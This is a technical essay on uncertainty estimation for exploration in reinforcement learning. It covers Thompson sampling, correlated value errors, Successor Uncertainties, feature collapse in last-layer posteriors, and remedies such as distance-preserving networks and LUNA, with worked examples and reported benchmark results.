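An agent can have the correct variance for every value and still explore no better than by choosing actions at random. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a whole value function and follows it for an episode, so its behaviour depends on both the size of the errors and how they are correlated across states.

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of 20 states. In each state it can leave for a known reward of 0 or go on. Only the reward R at the far end is uncertain, with posterior N(0, 1), and there is no discounting. The value of walking to the end is therefore R from every state, with variance 1. If the agent draws R once per episode and uses that draw in every state, it reaches the end whenever the draw is positive, which is in half of all episodes. If it draws a fresh value from N(0, 1) in each state, the variance in each state is still correct,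 but the agent reaches the end only if all 20 draws are positive, which happens in about one in a million episodes.

### Marginal and joint predictions

A marginal distribution describes one quantity, and a joint distribution describes several together. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with a coin in *From Predictions to Decisions*. One agent believes that each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. Another believes that the coin always lands the same way, which is heads with probability 2/3 and tails with probability 1/3. Both assign probability 1/3 to tails on the next toss, but for ten tails in a row the first assigns 1 in 59,049 and the second still assigns 1/3. A test that scores one toss at a time can't distinguish these agents, so *The Neural Testbed* (2021) also scores neural networks on joint predictions.

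The difference can change a decision. In another of their examples, a recommender picks two films out of four for a user who is equally likely to be either of two types. One film delights the first type and bores the second, and another does the reverse, so each has a 50 percent chance of success. The other two films have a 62 percent chance each. A recommender that ranks films individually picks the second pair, and the user has about a 13 percent chance of disliking both. The first pair almost always contains a film the user likes.

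For an exploring agent, the equivalent mistake is to start a plan and abandon it. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) describes a chain in which the best plan is either to leave at the first state or to go right all the way to the end, depending on which of two environments is real. If an agent samples each action with the probability that it is optimal in the current state, it leaves with probability 0.5 at every new state. It may therefore go right a few times and then leave, which is not the best plan in either environment.

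The paper's remedy still chooses an action separately in each state, but it uses the probability that the action is optimal given that the optimal path passes through that state. Once the agent has gone right, this probability is 1 for continuing. The paper proves that this method is equivalent to Thompson sampling with one policy per episode. Correlated draws are therefore one way to get consistent plans, and the natural one for an agent that samples value functions.

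### The binary tree task

In *Successor Uncertainties*, Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) designed a task that tests for this consistency. Their binary tree of size L is a single path through L states. In each state, one action moves the agent up to the next state and the other ends the episode with no reward. The only reward is 1, at the top. Each state has its own one-hot code, and the action that means "up" is chosen at random for each state. The task resembles the deep sea but, as Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, it is simpler, because a wrong move ends the episode at once and correct moves carry no penalty.

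Janz and colleagues prove a limit for agents that draw a value for each state and action and take the action with the highest draw. They assume that all the draws are independent, that each has a symmetric distribution, and that within any one state the distributions for all actions have the same centre. Then the probability that the agent carries out any given sequence of L actions is at most 2⁻ᴸ per episode. The proof has three steps:

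1. Subtract the common centre from all the draws in a state. This doesn't change which draw is highest, so the centre can be taken as zero.
2. Reverse the sign of every draw in the state. Because the draws are independent and symmetric, their joint distribution stays the same. An action that had the highest draw now has the lowest, so the two events are equally likely. They can't both happen, so each has a probability of at most 1/2.
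3. Draws in different states are independent, so the probabilities for the L states multiply to at most 2⁻ᴸ.

For L = 20 the limit is 1 in 1,048,576. The proof needs ties to be impossible, as they are with Gaussian draws.

The argument doesn't depend on the variances. With two actions, the difference between the draws is symmetric around zero, so the agent goes up half the time whether the standard deviation for "up" is 0.1 or 100. The agent built on the uncertainty Bellman equation adds independent noise to each value, so the limit applies to it however accurate its variances are. Keeping the same independent draws for the whole episode is no different from drawing again at every step, because the agent sees each state of the tree at most once per episode.

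The assumption of a common centre holds until the agent first sees a reward, because all its labels are zero until then. After the first success the estimates differ and the limit no longer applies, so it restricts only how soon the agent finds the reward. On the deep sea the odds are slightly worse, because the small penalty for moving right lowers the estimate for the correct action.

One way around the limit is to start every value estimate above the highest possible return. The estimates for actions the agent tries then fall, so it chooses untried actions in the same state. This works when the values are stored in a table, but Janz and colleagues object that in a neural network the optimism can disappear quickly, because training on visited states also lowers the estimates for unvisited states with overlapping features.

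They also argue that correct variances aren't necessary for Thompson sampling. If the agent multiplies every sampled value by 10, all the variances rise a hundredfold, but the best action in each draw stays the same. This is true, but it doesn't determine how large the errors should be relative to differences between the estimates, and agents that explore by adding a bonus do need the variance itself.

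### When the last-layer posterior is correlated

With one-hot features and a separate regression for each action, all the errors are independent. Until the first reward arrives, an agent that samples from this posterior meets all the conditions of the proof and moves up the tree no faster than it would by choosing actions uniformly at random. The limit does not apply to RLSVI, even with one-hot features, because each state's regression labels include the value just sampled for the next state.

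Shared features do correlate the errors, but not necessarily in a useful way. The preference for action 1 over action 2 in state s is φ(s)ᵀ(w₁ − w₂), and the covariance between the preferences in two states is

φ(s)ᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₂)φ(s′)

A draw that favours action 1 in one state tends to favour it in states with similar features. On the tree, "up" is action 1 in about half of the states and action 2 in the rest. This correlation helps when "up" is the same action in both states and hurts when it isn't. If two states have identical features but different correct actions, no draw favours the correct action in both. The agent needs the values of "up" to be correlated across all states, but with a separate regression for each action, the value of action 1 in one state is always independent of the value of action 2 in another.

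An agent can't work out the right correlations from features alone. There are 2ᴸ ways to assign "up" to the two actions, and each policy is right for exactly one of them, so an agent that knows nothing about the assignment succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴸ on average, whatever its correlations. It has to learn from experience where each action leads and correlate the values accordingly. BDQN's covariance matrix Σ depends on which features the agent has seen with each action, but not on where the action led. Where the action led affects only the labels, which are all zero at first and don't affect Σ.

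Janz and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They ran each agent with a one-hidden-layer network on five random seeds for up to 5,000 episodes. BDQN and the uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than uniformly random actions, whatever the settings. Random actions need about 0.69 × 2ᴸ episodes in the median case, so 5,000 episodes are typically enough only up to L = 12. Janz and colleagues proved the cause only for the uncertainty Bellman equation and suggested a similar one for BDQN.

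*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* reports that BDQN never found the goal in ten runs of 10,000 episodes on the 20 × 20 deep sea, where its regret matched plain DQN's. Random moves would also have about a 90 percent chance of never finding the goal, so the test can't distinguish BDQN from random exploration, but it does rule out BDQN exploring much better than random.

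### Tasks where an action means the same everywhere

Other experiments had shown BDQN solving chains of this kind easily. Janz and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Touati and colleagues as an example, and attribute the success to tied actions, meaning that the same action moves the agent forward in every state.

If a network has a single hidden unit whose output h(s) is always positive, such as a sigmoid, the value of action a is h(s)w_a. The action with the larger weight then has the higher value in every state. Half of all draws from the prior choose "up" everywhere, so the agent solves a tree of any size in a median of one episode. With d such units, a draw is certain to succeed if every weight for "up" exceeds the matching weight for "down". This has probability 2⁻ᵈ, which doesn't depend on L.

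A similar result holds for ReLU units, the most common kind, which output zero for negative inputs. With ten ReLU units and a tree of size 100, the formula of Janz and colleagues gives a median of at most about 780 episodes, whereas independent draws would need around 10³⁰. If the action that means "up" varies at random between states, the network with one positive unit still takes the same action everywhere, so it can succeed only if "up" is the same action in all L states. For L = 20, the probability of this is 1 in 524,288.

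With tied actions, an agent can benefit from a correlation that comes from its architecture and has nothing to do with what it has learned. According to Janz and colleagues, the chain experiments in the original bootstrapped DQN paper also had tied actions, so they are weaker evidence for that method than they seemed. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the standard deep sea in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has no trivial solutions because it has no tied actions.

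### Regression on rewards and successor features

Successor Uncertainties keeps Bayesian linear regression but applies it to immediate rewards instead of bootstrapped targets. The features φ(s,a) now depend on the action as well as the state, and all actions share a single weight vector w. The method assumes that the expected reward is linear:

E[r | s, a] = φ(s,a)ᵀw

The regression formula then gives a posterior N(m, Σ) over w.

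To get from rewards to returns, the agent adds up the features it expects to encounter. The successor features of a state and action under a policy π are the discounted sum of all future features:

ψ(s,a) = E[φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + γ²φ(s₂,a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

They satisfy a Bellman equation, ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γE[ψ(s′,a′)], so the agent can learn them by bootstrapping, as it would learn values. The value is then Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)ᵀw, and the covariance between any two values is

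Cov[Q(s,a), Q(s′,a′)] = ψ(s,a)ᵀΣψ(s′,a′)

Each draw of w gives one reward function, and from it a consistent value for every state and action. In the earlier example with s1 and s2, the reward variances are 0.01 and 0.5, and the successor features of s1 are (1, 0.9). The variance at s1 is then 0.415, which is correct, and the errors at the two states have a correlation of 0.99. In the loop with γ = 0.99, ψ is 100, so the variance is the full 10,000v.

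A tree of size 2 shows how the covariance helps the agent climb. Suppose σ_p = σ_n = 1, there is no discounting, and the policy picks either action with equal probability. The agent has tried both actions nine times in the first state. In the second it has tried "down" nine times but never "up". The reward for each tried action has a variance of 0.1, and the untried one has a variance of 1. The preference for "up" over "down" has a mean of zero in both states. Its variances are 0.475 and 1.1, and the covariance is

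½(1 − 0.1) = 0.45

The correlation is therefore 0.62, and when "up" has the higher sampled value in the first state, it also has the higher sampled value in the second with probability 0.71. The agent takes both steps up in 36 percent of episodes, compared with 25 percent for independent draws. The uncertain reward at the top is part of the value of "up" in both states, so a high draw for that reward raises the sampled value of both moves.

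Janz and colleagues prove a more general statement about trees. If a draw prefers "up" in every state below one that the agent has visited N times, then it prefers "up" in that state too with probability above one half. This holds for all but a small fraction of possible histories, at most 3 percent for N = 20. The theorem assumes one-hot features for each state and action, random exploration so far, and exact successor features for a random policy. It doesn't establish how far above one half the probability is, and even 0.6 per step would give only one success in 27,000 episodes at L = 20.

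The stronger evidence comes from experiments. Successor Uncertainties solved large tree problems, and bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation to come close. On the deep sea problem, the learning time of Successor Uncertainties grew as about the 2.5th power of the grid size, compared with the third power reported for bootstrapped DQN with prior functions.

### The Atari version and its scores

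On Atari, a network learns φ and ψ by minimizing three errors together, in the successor features, the reward and the Q-value. The Q-value error is redundant in theory, but Janz and colleagues found that including it improved performance. The network's output weights supply the mean, and the regression supplies only Σ, which gradually discounts old data. The feature vector has 64 entries and a fixed length of 1, so a state can't get a low reward variance merely because it barely activates the features. The agent draws one w at the start of each episode and uses it throughout.

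The table gives scores on 49 games after 200 million frames, where 1 is human level.

| Agent | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 1.06 | 2.09 | 5.95 | 38 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.76 | 1.60 | 5.16 | 33 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 0.38 | 1.07 | 4.14 | 25 |
| DQN with ε-greedy | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 24 |

Successor Uncertainties beat bootstrapped DQN on 36 games and the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43. The Successor Uncertainties scores are averages over three seeds, and the scores for the other two methods are published figures. The uncertainty Bellman equation's score of 499 on Montezuma's Revenge suggests that its figures come from the one-step version. That is a fair comparison, since Successor Uncertainties also uses one-step updates. Janz and colleagues left out BDQN because its published results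 cover few games and use a non-standard test.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better exploration. Among games with rare rewards, Successor Uncertainties scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and did worse than bootstrapped DQN on Private Eye (133 against 1,813), but did much better on Venture (1,422 against 213). Some of its largest gains were on games with frequent rewards, such as Space Invaders (13,754 against 2,893). Predicting rewards and successor features also changes how the network learns its features, which could raise scores by itself. A run with the same network but no sampling would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

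### What Successor Uncertainties leaves out

Janz and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the transition probabilities as known. It averages successor features over the transitions seen so far, and its posterior covers only the rewards. Suppose an action has been tried twice, leading once to a state with a known reward of 1 and once to no reward. The action's value is the unknown probability of success, which has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.22 under a uniform prior. Successor Uncertainties would put the value at about 0.5 with almost no uncertainty.

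They also mention that the method evaluates a single policy, the average of the policies that its draws imply, whereas full posterior sampling would find the best policy for each sampled environment. On the tree, this weakens the effect of distant rewards. Under a random policy, the covariance between two states halves with every step between them, so at ten steps it is about a thousandth of its full size. The effect recovers only as the average policy comes to favour "up".

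Flennerhag and colleagues raise a broader objection, which applies to any posterior over the last layer alone. Consistent variances must satisfy a Bellman equation at every state and action, but with d features the covariance matrix has only d² entries. In general, no solution exists once there are more than d² distinct state-action pairs, which is 4,096 for 64 features. The proof assumes that the features have Bellman errors and that these errors are essentially random. Exact successor features have no Bellman errors, so every draw of w gives a consistent value function however many states there are. Learned successor features do have errors, so the objection applies to them.

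Flennerhag and colleagues also tested Successor Uncertainties on a version of the deep sea problem where, at each step, a bad transition occurs with probability 1/N and the agent can't recover from it within the episode. Methods that sample value functions, including Successor Uncertainties, did well without this randomness. With it, Successor Uncertainties suffered what they call a "catastrophic loss of performance". An agent that ignores uncertainty about transitions would be expected to fail this way, but bootstrapped DQN, which doesn't treat one set of transition estimates as certain, also lost much of its score. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute both failures to biased value uncertainty in general and did not test the transition estimates separately.

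## What is lost when the learned features are taken as known

Successor Uncertainties correlates errors across states, and the uncertainty Bellman equation carries uncertainty back along a path, but both treat the feature map φ as known, even though the network learned it from the same limited data as the last layer. Another feature map may fit those data equally well and still give a different value to a state the agent has never visited. A covariance matrix over the last-layer weights can't represent that difference.

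### Variance within and between feature maps

Suppose an agent had a posterior over feature maps as well as over weights. The law of total variance then gives the exact variance of any value:

Var[Q(s)] = E_φ[ Var(Q(s) | φ) ] + Var_φ( E[Q(s) | φ] )

All expectations and variances here are conditional on the data, and those with the subscript φ are taken over the posterior distribution of feature maps. The within-map variance, E_φ[Var(Q(s) | φ)], is the uncertainty about the value that would remain if φ were known, averaged over the maps. The between-map variance, Var_φ(E[Q(s) | φ]), measures how much the maps' best estimates of the value differ.

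Last-layer regression computes the variance φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s) for the one feature map that training produced. It leaves out the between-map variance, which can only make the total too small. It also uses that one map's variance in place of the average over maps, which can make the total too small or too large.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) applies the same law to ensembles whose members each predict a noise variance. There the averaged term is aleatoric, whereas here both terms are epistemic.

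A small example shows how much uncertainty can be lost when the learned features are taken as known. An agent has visited state A 99 times, always with a label of 1, and has never visited state B. There is one feature, and σ_p = σ_n = 1. Two feature maps are equally plausible at the start. Both have φ(A) = 1, but map 1 has φ(B) = 1 and map 2 has φ(B) = −1. The data come only from A, where the maps agree, so both give the labels the same probability and remain equally plausible. Under either map, the weight has mean 99/100 = 0.99 and variance 1/100 = 0.01.

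| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Both maps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Variance at A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Estimate at B | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Variance at B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.9801 = 0.9901 |

The correct standard deviation at B is about 1, but the last-layer method gives 0.1 whichever map training finds. More visits to A widen the gap. After 9,999 visits, each map gives a variance of 0.0001 at B, while the total variance is 0.9999.

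The agent would also underestimate what it could learn by going to B. If a visit produced a label of 1, the probability of map 1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.88, and the total variance would fall from 0.99 to 0.43. Under the last-layer formula, one visit would reduce the variance at B only from 0.0100 to 0.0099, so the trip would look pointless.

### Feature collapse

Map 1 gives A and B the same feature vector, so every draw of w gives them equal values, and the last layer computes the same uncertainty for both. This is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with a network trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane. Without any constraint, the network mapped the whole plane onto a line and placed a point that belonged to neither cluster on top of one of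 them. Separating two clusters takes only one direction in feature space, and the training loss doesn't penalize the network for discarding the others.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) suggests that feature collapse is one reason uncertainty measures based on distance or density in feature space have done worse than ensembles of networks.

Keeping the features of different states apart isn't enough, however. Map 2 puts B at the opposite end of the feature axis from A, but the variance at B is still 0.01 because it depends on the square of the feature.

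### Before the first reward

Collapse matters most to an exploring agent before it has found any reward. All its labels are then zero, so any feature map fits them perfectly with w = 0. One such map assigns the feature 1 to every state. After 1,000 observations of an action, the variance of its value is 1/1001 (a standard deviation of about 0.03) in every state, visited or not. An optimistic agent adds the same bonus everywhere, so the bonus no longer favours new states. A Thompson sampling agent draws one number per action, so it prefers the same action in every state until its next draw.

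The zero rewards affect Σ only indirectly, through the features, by not training the network to distinguish one state from another. Σ doesn't depend on the labels themselves, so with one-hot features, 1,000 zero labels in other states would leave the variance at an unvisited state at 1.

Some training methods push the features towards the constant map. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pulls the learned features towards zero, leaving only the last layer's constant feature, which always equals 1. In BDQN, when y and m are both zero, only the φᵀΣφ term of the average feature loss remains, and every gradient step on it shrinks the features. Total collapse is still an extreme case. A plain DQN that already predicts zero receives almost no gradient, so it keeps much of its random initial feature map.

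The between-map variance is zero here because every map estimates a value of zero everywhere. The last-layer method gets the within-map variance wrong. Suppose a second map, like the constant map, gives all visited states the same feature, but gives the unvisited state B a separate one. Both maps assign the same probability to the labels. The variance at B is 1/1001 under the constant map and 1 under the second map, so the average is 0.50. An agent that happened to learn the constant map would report 0.001.

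### Merging states that differ in irrelevant ways

O'Donoghue and colleagues present the merging of states as an advantage. In their Breakout example, features that track the ball and leave out the background give a "task-relevant measure of uncertainty".

The argument has merit because an agent that treated every new screen as unknown would never finish exploring. In the example, map 1 is right if B is just A with a different background.

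The network can learn which distinctions matter only from the labels it has seen. Suppose a room contains a lever that opens a distant door, and the agent has never reached the door. The returns have been the same with the lever up and down, so the network may give both positions the same features. This fits the data but is wrong for the task, and the agent would find out only by going through the door. The agent therefore has the least evidence about what matters when it most needs to explore. In games with frequent rewards, the network gets this evidence early, so treating the features as known is easier to defend.

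Ignoring the between-map variance is safe only when the agent is nearly certain that the merge is right. If map 1 has probability p, the between-map variance at B is 4p(1 − p) × 0.9801. Even at p = 0.99 this is 0.039, which brings the total to 0.049, almost five times the variance from the last-layer method.

### Features trained by marginal likelihood

If ordinary training does not push the network to keep states apart, a Bayesian objective might seem to help. Deep kernel learning places a Gaussian process on a network's outputs and trains the network by maximizing the marginal likelihood. With a linear kernel, this is the last-layer model. People often expect the marginal likelihood's complexity penalty to prevent overfitting.

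In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found that a deep kernel model can overfit more than the same network trained on squared error. On a one-dimensional problem with 200 points, the deep kernel model produced a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly. The learned kernel gave nearly every pair of inputs a correlation close to 1, so the model treated distant points as nearly the same.

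Their explanation starts from the formula for the marginal likelihood. Write K = σ_p²K̂ and λ = σ_n²/σ_p². Then, up to a constant,

log p(y) = −yᵀ(K̂ + λI)⁻¹y / (2σ_p²) − ½ log det(K̂ + λI) − (N/2) log σ_p²

The best value of σ_p² is yᵀ(K̂ + λI)⁻¹y / N. With this value, the term that measures the fit equals −N/2 for every kernel. Ober and colleagues conclude that a model can then improve mainly by reducing the determinant, most easily by correlating all the points. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the same argument to explain feature collapse.

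Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that the best σ_p² itself depends on the kernel. Substituting it everywhere gives

−(N/2) log( yᵀ(K̂ + λI)⁻¹y / N ) − ½ log det(K̂ + λI)

and the part with y still rewards a good fit. If the original argument were complete, they point out, an ordinary squared-exponential kernel would always learn a huge length-scale and fit nearly straight lines, which doesn't happen.

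Their algebra is right and weakens the explanation, but it doesn't remove the overfitting that Ober and colleagues measured. A flexible network can fit the labels and also correlate points that shouldn't be correlated, whereas a squared-exponential kernel has too few hyperparameters to do both.

The reply also offers no protection before the first reward. With σ_p = σ_n = 1 and all labels zero, every kernel fits the labels equally well, so only the determinant term affects the comparison. For 1,000 different visited states, −½ log det(K + I) is −3.5 with the constant feature and −346.6 with one-hot features, so the marginal likelihood favours the constant map by a factor of about e³⁴³. This preference for a simple explanation is reasonable on the visited states. But a map that is constant on those states and different elsewhere has the same marginal likelihood as one that is constant everywhere,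 so the objective gives the agent no information about whether an unvisited state is new.

On real data, Ober and colleagues found that a higher marginal likelihood often went with worse predictions. The table shows results for a model that predicts a person's age from a photograph. They first trained the network normally, then fine-tuned it together with the Gaussian process, using small or larger batches of data. Higher values are better in every row.

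| | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective (bound on marginal likelihood) | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Log-likelihood on training data | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Log-likelihood on test data | −4.74 | −10.43 |

The noise in small batches seems to protect the model by making the objective harder to exploit. Larger batches slightly reduced the typical size of the test error, so it was mainly the uncertainty estimates that got worse. Each figure averages only three runs, and the test results vary considerably between runs.

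Wilson and colleagues recommend choosing the training method to suit the problem. Their options include training the network first and then freezing it, weight decay, and a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores how well part of the data predicts the rest. In their earlier work, the conditional version improved deep kernel learning, especially on small datasets. Wilson and colleagues and Ober and colleagues also suggest treating the network's weights as uncertain. When Ober and colleagues sampled those weights too, the one-dimensional model no longer overfitted, and its uncertainty grew away from the data. Sampling the weights averages over feature maps, so it includes the between-map variance, but it takes much more computation.

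Overfitting of this kind remains a concern in large models. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) warns that flexible features can make a language model's last-layer posterior too narrow. It attributes part of the problem to standard low-rank fine-tuning, which concentrates its updates in too few directions, and uses an adapter designed to spread them out.

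### Preserving distances

Several methods keep a single feature map but prevent it from merging states that look different. They aim for a map that satisfies

a·|s − s′| ≤ |φ(s) − φ(s′)| ≤ b·|s − s′|

for some positive constants a and b, where the bars measure distance. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound makes the features change smoothly. Mathematicians call such a map bi-Lipschitz.

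Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe three ways to build a network that keeps the distances between inputs within fixed bounds. The first is a penalty on the network's gradients, which is simple but sensitive to its weight in the loss. The second is a reversible network, which can guarantee the property but needs much more memory. They choose the third, which combines spectral normalization with residual connections. Spectral normalization rescales each weight matrix to limit how much it can stretch a distance. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most c < 1, the whole layer multiplies them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

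These limits loosen quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten such layers can shrink a distance by a factor of 1,000 or stretch it by a factor of 58. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalization, a standard rescaling step between layers, could stretch distances up to about 12 times in trained residual networks, so they limited that step as well.

A distance-preserving map doesn't help if the last layer stays linear. Map 2 keeps A and B two units apart and still reports 0.01. These methods therefore also replace the linear kernel with one that falls off with distance. A squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1 gives A and B a correlation of e⁻² = 0.135 before any data, and the variance at B after 99 visits to A is

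1 − 0.135² × 0.99 = 0.98

If the features had collapsed, the same kernel would give 0.01, so the repair needs both parts.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this with a network trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and then shown SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They measured the probability that the network gives an unfamiliar image a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

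| Deep kernel method | Unconstrained network | Distance-preserving network |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

The improvement is large, but the unconstrained networks also had a different, older architecture that was about two percentage points less accurate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. The final method took only 3 percent longer to run than an ordinary classifier.

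SNGP, a related method, uses the same constraint but approximates the Gaussian process with a finite set of random features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained it on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. With 1,000 points its uncertainty in the gap was wide, but with a million points it was as narrow as in regions full of data. A finite set of features makes the model linear again, so enough data elsewhere can determine every weight.

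Gillis and Trappenberg report that SNGP matches an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but note that estimates from single networks are sensitive to architecture and training choices. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026), Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues found that SNGP scored 0.85 on the house-number test and an ordinary Bayesian last layer scored 0.88. On a harder test with similar-looking photographs, SNGP scored 0.52, close to chance, and the ordinary last layer scored 0.62. The technique is still used, for example in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026), which adds spectral normalization to a residual network to avoid feature collapse.

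In reinforcement learning, one must also choose which distance to preserve. In Breakout, changing the background alters many pixels and moving the ball alters few, so a map that preserves pixel distance ranks these changes in the opposite order to what O'Donoghue and colleagues wanted. Loose bounds allow the network to correct this, but they also allow it to nearly merge states that matter.

The constraint also does not supply the between-map variance. In the example, the visits to A contain no information about the length-scale, so values of 1 and 4 fit them equally well. A length-scale of 1 gives B an estimate of 0.13 with variance 0.98, while a length-scale of 4 gives an estimate of 0.87 with variance 0.23. If the two are equally plausible, the average variance is 0.61 and the disagreement between the estimates adds 0.14. The correct total is 0.74, so a method that uses one map and one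 length-scale is too confident if it reports 0.23 and too uncertain if it reports 0.98.

### Auxiliary losses and random features

*Spectral Bellman Method* trains the features φ to have a low inherent Bellman error as well as to predict values. This error is the largest misfit, over all value functions linear in φ, that remains after applying a Bellman update and fitting the result with another linear function of φ. When it is low, the features can represent the current value function and also the updates of every other linear one. Thompson sampling needs this because it acts on sampled value functions that may be far from the current estimate. Flennerhag and colleagues' objection to last-layer posteriors also depended on such errors.

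Features can collapse even when the inherent Bellman error is low. If all rewards are zero and φ is 1 everywhere, a linear value function is a constant w, and its Bellman update is the constant γw. The features represent this update perfectly, so the error is zero. To prevent collapse, an auxiliary loss therefore also needs a target that differs between states, such as the next screen, since screens differ even when rewards don't.

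Such a target can keep the features of visited states distinct, but it doesn't determine the features of unvisited ones. In the example, any loss computed from visits to A is the same for both maps, because they agree there. Training will still produce some φ(B), but its value comes from how the network generalizes, not from evidence about B. Adding more tasks reduces the number of maps that fit, which may shrink the between-map variance, but the last-layer formula still omits whatever variance remains.

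An agent can also avoid collapse by using features that are never trained, because zero rewards then can't change them. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an exploration bonus from Bayesian kernel methods and random features, and computes it in closed form without backpropagation. But random features aren't adapted to the differences that matter for the task, and a finite set of them can also have the problem that SNGP had with a million points.

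### Training features for diverse predictions

Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* that a last-layer posterior is uncertain at a point only if the features allow functions that fit the data and differ at that point. Ordinary training doesn't reward such features, because functions that differ away from the data don't improve the fit. These functions also require larger weights, so weight decay discourages them. Without weight decay, some random initializations produce useful features, but most don't.

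Thakur and colleagues found the same weakness in features trained by marginal likelihood. They also claim that, without a penalty on the weights, making the features larger can always increase this objective. That appears to be a mistake, because with a single feature of size c, a label has variance c²σ_p² + σ_n², so its probability density falls towards zero as c grows.

Choosing settings on held-out data doesn't help much, because two models can score almost identically on test points from the training distribution even if only one of them is uncertain where there are no data.

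Their method, LUNA, trains for diversity directly:

1. It attaches several linear outputs to the shared features and trains each one to fit the labels.
2. It adds a penalty when two outputs have similar slopes with respect to the input, so that they extrapolate differently.
3. It discards these outputs and runs ordinary Bayesian regression on the features.

LUNA chooses its settings by keeping the models that score in the top 10 percent on held-out data, then picking the one with the most diverse outputs.

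The tests used small datasets with the data in the middle of one variable's range removed. The table shows how much higher the epistemic uncertainty was inside the gap than outside. A figure near zero or below means the model was no less certain where it had no data.

| Dataset and variable with the gap | Ordinary last layer | SNGP | LUNA | Ensemble of networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, speed ratio | 24% | 38% | 59% | 27% |
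| Concrete, cement | −6% | −6% | 56% | 121% |
| Concrete, superplasticizer | 5% | −3% | 416% | 163% |
| Boston housing, rooms | −7% | −11% | −11% | −6% |
| Boston housing, social status | −6% | −6% | 29% | 19% |
| Boston housing, pupils per teacher | −4% | −7% | 61% | 40% |

LUNA and the ensemble were clearly more uncertain inside the gap on five of the six, and the ordinary last layer on only one. But LUNA's figures vary a great deal between runs, and the 416 percent has a standard deviation of about 198. LUNA's errors in that gap were also somewhat larger, at 10.1 compared with 8.5 for the ordinary last layer. Elsewhere the errors were mostly similar.

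The LUNA features were also more useful for later learning. Thakur and colleagues froze each feature map and fitted the last layer to new data from a gap where the true function varied unexpectedly. Models using the LUNA features adapted easily, while those using features from ordinary training or SNGP did not, even with more features. An exploring agent often faces the same problem, because the states it reaches later may require distinctions that its early data did not.

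Diverse features can recover the missing uncertainty in the A and B example. Suppose one network contains both maps as two features, each divided by √2 to keep the overall length at 1. Then φ(A) = (0.71, 0.71) and φ(B) = (0.71, −0.71), which are at right angles. After 99 visits to A, the variance at B is 1, very close to the correct 0.99. Including both maps as features turns the disagreement between them into uncertainty about the last-layer weights.

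This works only if the features contain the right alternatives in the right proportions. If map 1 had probability 0.99, the correct variance at B would be 0.049, but the combined map would still give 1. Multiplying the two features by √0.99 and √0.01, instead of dividing both by √2, would give the correct variance, but this requires knowing the probability of each map. LUNA doesn't estimate these probabilities, and its uncertainty in a gap depends on the strength of the diversity penalty, the number of outputs and the random initialization. That uncertainty can therefore be useful for ranking states by novelty, but its size is somewhat arbitrary.

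### Borrowing uncertainty from the earlier layers

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues keep the trained network and the closed-form regression, but widen the prior on the last layer to account for the layers below it. They start from a linear approximation of the whole network, in which a small change to any weight changes the output in proportion to the gradient for that weight. The gradients for all the weights then serve as features. Those for the last layer are φ(s), and there may be millions of others.

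The method looks for a matrix M such that Mφ(s) approximates these other gradients on the training data. It then replaces the prior covariance I with I + MᵀM, which gives the variance

φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ/σ_n² + (I + MᵀM)⁻¹)⁻¹φ

with σ_p = 1. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that this is never smaller than the ordinary last-layer variance. It takes no more computation at prediction time than the ordinary method, because the matrices have the same size.

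The correction more than halved regret on the wheel bandit, an exploration test that Harrison and colleagues also used. Regret fell from 1.20 to 0.48 percent of a random agent's on the easiest version and from 55.8 to 21.8 percent on the hardest. But the variational last layer of Harrison and colleagues, which treats only the last layer as uncertain, had regret of 0.46 and 24.4 percent on the same versions. Much of the gain might therefore come from better uncertainty scales rather than from uncertainty about the features. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also set the noise variance from recent prediction errors, which affects how quickly the uncertainty shrinks.

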